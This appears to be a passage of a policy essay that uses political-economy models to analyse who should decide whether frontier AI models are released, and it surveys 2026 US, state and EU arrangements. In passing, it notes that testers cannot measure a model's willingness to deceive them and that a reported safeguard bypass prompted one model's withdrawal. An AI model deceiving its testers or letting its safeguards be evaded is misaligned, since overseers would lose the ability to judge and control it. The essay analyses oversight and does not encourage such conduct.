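Whether a system is too dangerous to release is a technical question. But the answer also moves money between companies, because a company that gets approval a month before its rivals may take their customers. Permanently blocking a release also determines how much progress the public gives up.

Lobbying could remove most of an expert's advantage over voters. Suppose an official judges danger correctly 80 per cent of the time. If she only publishes test results, companies gain little by influencing her, and she shares the public's goals with probability 0.8. If she can also block a release, lobbying and the hope of a later job reduce that probability to 0.6. By the formula for officials who can be wrong, she is right 68 per cent of the time in the first role and 56 per cent in the second, about the same as the 55 per cent assumed earlier for voters on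 a technical question. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a reason to keep testing separate from approval. The separation works only if a failed test doesn't automatically block a release, because otherwise companies would lobby the tester.

The models therefore suggest dividing the release decision. Politicians would set the limit on risk, a testing body would publish its findings, and an official would apply the limit and give reasons. A politician could overrule the official, but would have to do so publicly and accept some loss, as in Lohmann's model of central banking.

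This arrangement needs a limit that officials can apply, and specialists disagree about whether one exists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen says the hardest part of current American policy is defining a "covered frontier model", one powerful enough to need government review. An article in Just Security argues that a benchmark for cyber attacks solves the problem in that field, leaving only a political choice. Both may be right, since testers can count the flaws a model exploits but have no comparable count for its willingness to deceive them.

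Legislators have tried to avoid the difficulty by using the amount of computation spent on training a model as a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why this proxy becomes outdated quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained ability from thinking longer about each question. It also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

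In Alesina and Tabellini's two-task model, a line that no longer catches the most dangerous AI models is a mandate that no longer fits. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a new technique makes the line miss those models. If the official is worth having only while the chance of a good fit is above 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, someone must review the line about every seven or eight months. Few legislatures work that fast, and anyone else who can revise the line more often has part of the power to set the goal.

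Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. They count only five to ten such firms in the United States. A spending threshold should last longer than a technical one, although it only determines which companies the regulator watches, not what it forbids.

### Who decides in December 2026

American practice differs a good deal from this division. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory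 licence.

The NSA is a plausible judge of cyber attacks, so the order gives a technical question to specialists. But Alesina and Tabellini's official works hard because outsiders can see how well she does, and here the test and the framework are both secret. In September, a coalition asked for the framework to be published (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected that most employees of the AI companies lack the security clearance to learn how the system works. Those employees are among the few people qualified to judge the testers' work.

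The government soon went further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently triggered the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a wider release in July.

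The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. It accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with the same secret power could approve a model from a company his family had invested in and hold back a competitor's. In the models' terms, the person with the most to gain from the commercial part of the decision also controls the technical part.

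In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The pledges are voluntary. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later agreed dates with the companies. They will hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards by 31 January, but the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

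An auditor whom the company hires and can replace has a career concern, but the future employers she wants to impress are other AI companies. Alesina and Tabellini raise this problem in a footnote about regulated firms offering jobs. Public audit reports would help, since an auditor who missed a danger would lose her standing with everyone.

State laws rely more on elected officials. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In California and New York, voters elect the attorney general, who can take offenders to court. An attorney general who wants re-election has reason to be strict, as elected electricity regulators seem to be, but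 judges decide the cases.

The EU comes closest to having an insulated regulator. Its AI Office is a department of the European Commission, which can demand information about general-purpose models, order changes and fine companies. Voters cannot remove commissioners, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole and by a two-thirds vote.

The AI security institutes only test and advise. Britain's is part of a government department and cannot block a release. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests the models that companies choose to share. The James Madison Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have shared theirs since 2024, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports a later agreement with those three companies.

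| Who acts | Who can remove them | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | The president | Decides which models are covered, though companies join voluntarily |
| Commerce Secretary | The president | Can force a withdrawal through export controls |
| White House task force | The president | Negotiates voluntary commitments |
| Companies' outside auditors | The companies | Advise the board |
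| Attorneys general of California and New York | Voters | Can sue |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The European Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Can order changes and fine |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The government of the day | Test and advise |

No American in the table with power over a release is an unaccountable official in Maskin and Tirole's sense.

### Insulation after Trump v. Slaughter

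Congress could not easily change that. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose members could by law be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two of them, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. A lower court reinstated one, Rebecca Slaughter, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld the same protection. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

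The majority reasoned that officers who use the president's power must answer to him, as he answers to the people. Vlaicu's model has a similar chain of accountability, whose benefits depend on a supervisor who knows more than voters and shares their goals. The majority replied to defenders of independence that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. This fits Maskin and Tirole's remark that most appointed officials have supervisors of some kind.

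On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her job. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the protection as narrow and based on the historical tradition of independent monetary policy. An AI regulator has no such tradition, so a "Federal Reserve for AI" would probably fail in court, even if the economic argument for independent central banks also applied to AI.

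The ruling may leave room for an independent tester. The Court said that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and it did not settle the limits of that power. A body that only examines models and publishes what it finds, as the Government Accountability Office does for federal programmes, has a better chance of keeping its protection than one that can block a release. So American law seems most likely to allow delegation of the same work that, under the models, is best suited to an insulated expert. Federal judges also keep their life tenure and could review whether a decision to stop a release followed the law, though they would bring no special knowledge of AI. Jones Day says the ruling does not directly settle the position of lower-ranking officers and civil servants.

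Weaker insulation makes policy less stable. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, expects agency policy to swing more between administrations, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*. Suppose an AI company can spend $100 million on safety equipment that will save it $150 million if the present rules last and nothing if the next president drops them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected saving is $75 million, so the company does not buy the equipment. Tucker's demand for credible commitment is then hard to meet unless Congress writes the rules themselves into law.

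Three bills now before Congress or in draft would do some of that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The president could presumably dismiss the head of such a regulator at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* interprets the federal constitution's grant of power to the president, so it does not stop states or the EU from protecting their own regulators from dismissal.

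### Whether politicians keep the money and hand over the blame

Alesina and Tabellini predict that politicians will keep control of policies over which rival lobbies compete with campaign money, and will delegate risky tasks that could bring them blame. The White House has kept control over which AI models are released and when, a decision over which several very rich companies compete. It has also opposed creating a new regulator. A machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists avoiding new regulatory bodies and overriding state AI laws among the framework's aims.

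The companies are responsible for catching dangers in their own systems, the job in which a failure would bring the most blame. Trump said they should police themselves. When the task force started work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

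The prediction has held up well so far, except for the part about blame. Delegating a task protects a politician from blame only if he cannot take it back, and everyone knows that this government made a company withdraw two models in June. After a disaster, voters would ask why it had not done so again. The task force's members also include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and politicians who wanted to distance themselves from AI would be unlikely to put those two on the task force.

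The part about money lacks direct evidence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the June order gives the White House chief of staff a specific role in the provision on covered models, while offices with more cyber expertise only advise. That puts a political manager close to the decision, but it doesn't show that anyone bought influence. The administration may have kept control because the first alarming models raised questions of national security, which presidents always handle, or because it dislikes regulators on principle. Trump also has less reason to raise money because he cannot run again, though his party still needs it.

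The votes on the three bills could be a better test. If Alesina and Tabellini are right, members of Congress who raise money from several competing AI companies should resist giving release decisions to an independent regulator. They should object less to regulating a part of the industry that one company dominates.

### A supervisor's discretion and how it might spread

The most developed argument for giving officials wide discretion over AI companies is *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It defines supervision as an arrangement in which government staff can collect information from companies and have considerable freedom in deciding what to do about it, as bank supervisors do. The article acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have real power with little oversight. It recommends supervision only where no other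 kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that supervising the leading AI developers meets all three conditions.

The models support part of this. If written rules go out of date within months, a legislature must choose between obsolete rules and officials who can adapt them, and in Gailmard and Patty's model civil servants become experts only if they expect some discretion. But whether the benefits of delegating outweigh the dangers depends on s, the chance that the supervisor shares the public's goals, and a more important decision increases both the harm from a bad supervisor and the value of a good one. An official who is right 56 per cent of the time is not a better choice when the decision matters more. The hardest condition to meet is therefore that supervision could work, particularly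 as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the American government as short of technical expertise in this field.

Dean Ball thinks that a regulator of AI models would go wrong even if its founders meant well and wrote its law carefully. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines the agency that SB 1047 would have created. Its staff must prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are rare and the FBI would take over if one happened, so they need another way to show their worth. Then parents start to teach their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The agency has no authority over schools, but it does regulate the general-purpose models the parents are using, and it holds safety certificates with ambiguous wording. It writes a stern letter, demands documents, and perhaps supports a lawsuit,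 and the grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

Career concerns explain why the staff might behave like this. Suppose ability has a variance of 1, and luck accounts for nearly everything outsiders can see about catastrophe prevention, with a variance of 24. Each unit of effort on prevention then adds only 0.04 to an official's reputation. If complaints about school software have a luck variance of 1, each unit of effort there adds 0.5. She will work on schools unless future employers care more than 12.5 times as much about catastrophes. Tirole's Justice Department lawyer, who chases winnable cases, has the same problem, and so would any regulator whose successes outsiders can't see.

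The story also assumes an agency that depends on legislators for money and powers, so it is more a description of what happens when officials are not independent than an argument against independent officials. It suggests closing the routes that the agency uses to extend its reach. In the version of SB 1047 that Ball discusses, the agency could change the computation threshold for adapted versions of existing models at will, and so extend its reach to schools or law firms. A legislature could keep that power for itself, though updates would then be slower. It could also give the agency a task that outsiders can see it do well, such as publishing tests that they can repeat, which would raise the 0.04.

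A harder objection, raised in a reader's comment beneath the article, is that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will panic and pass a law broader and worse than the one Ball opposes.

The events of June 2026 support part of that comment. Congress had created no model regulator, but official discretion over AI still grew when the government stretched export laws written for another purpose to withdraw two models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable, so the people it targeted could not object by voting. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point becomes a political tool for whoever inherits it. That danger is real, but refusing to build a choke point did not prevent it. A narrow law with a public test, a time limit and a right of appeal would give the next president less freedom than the present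 arrangement does.
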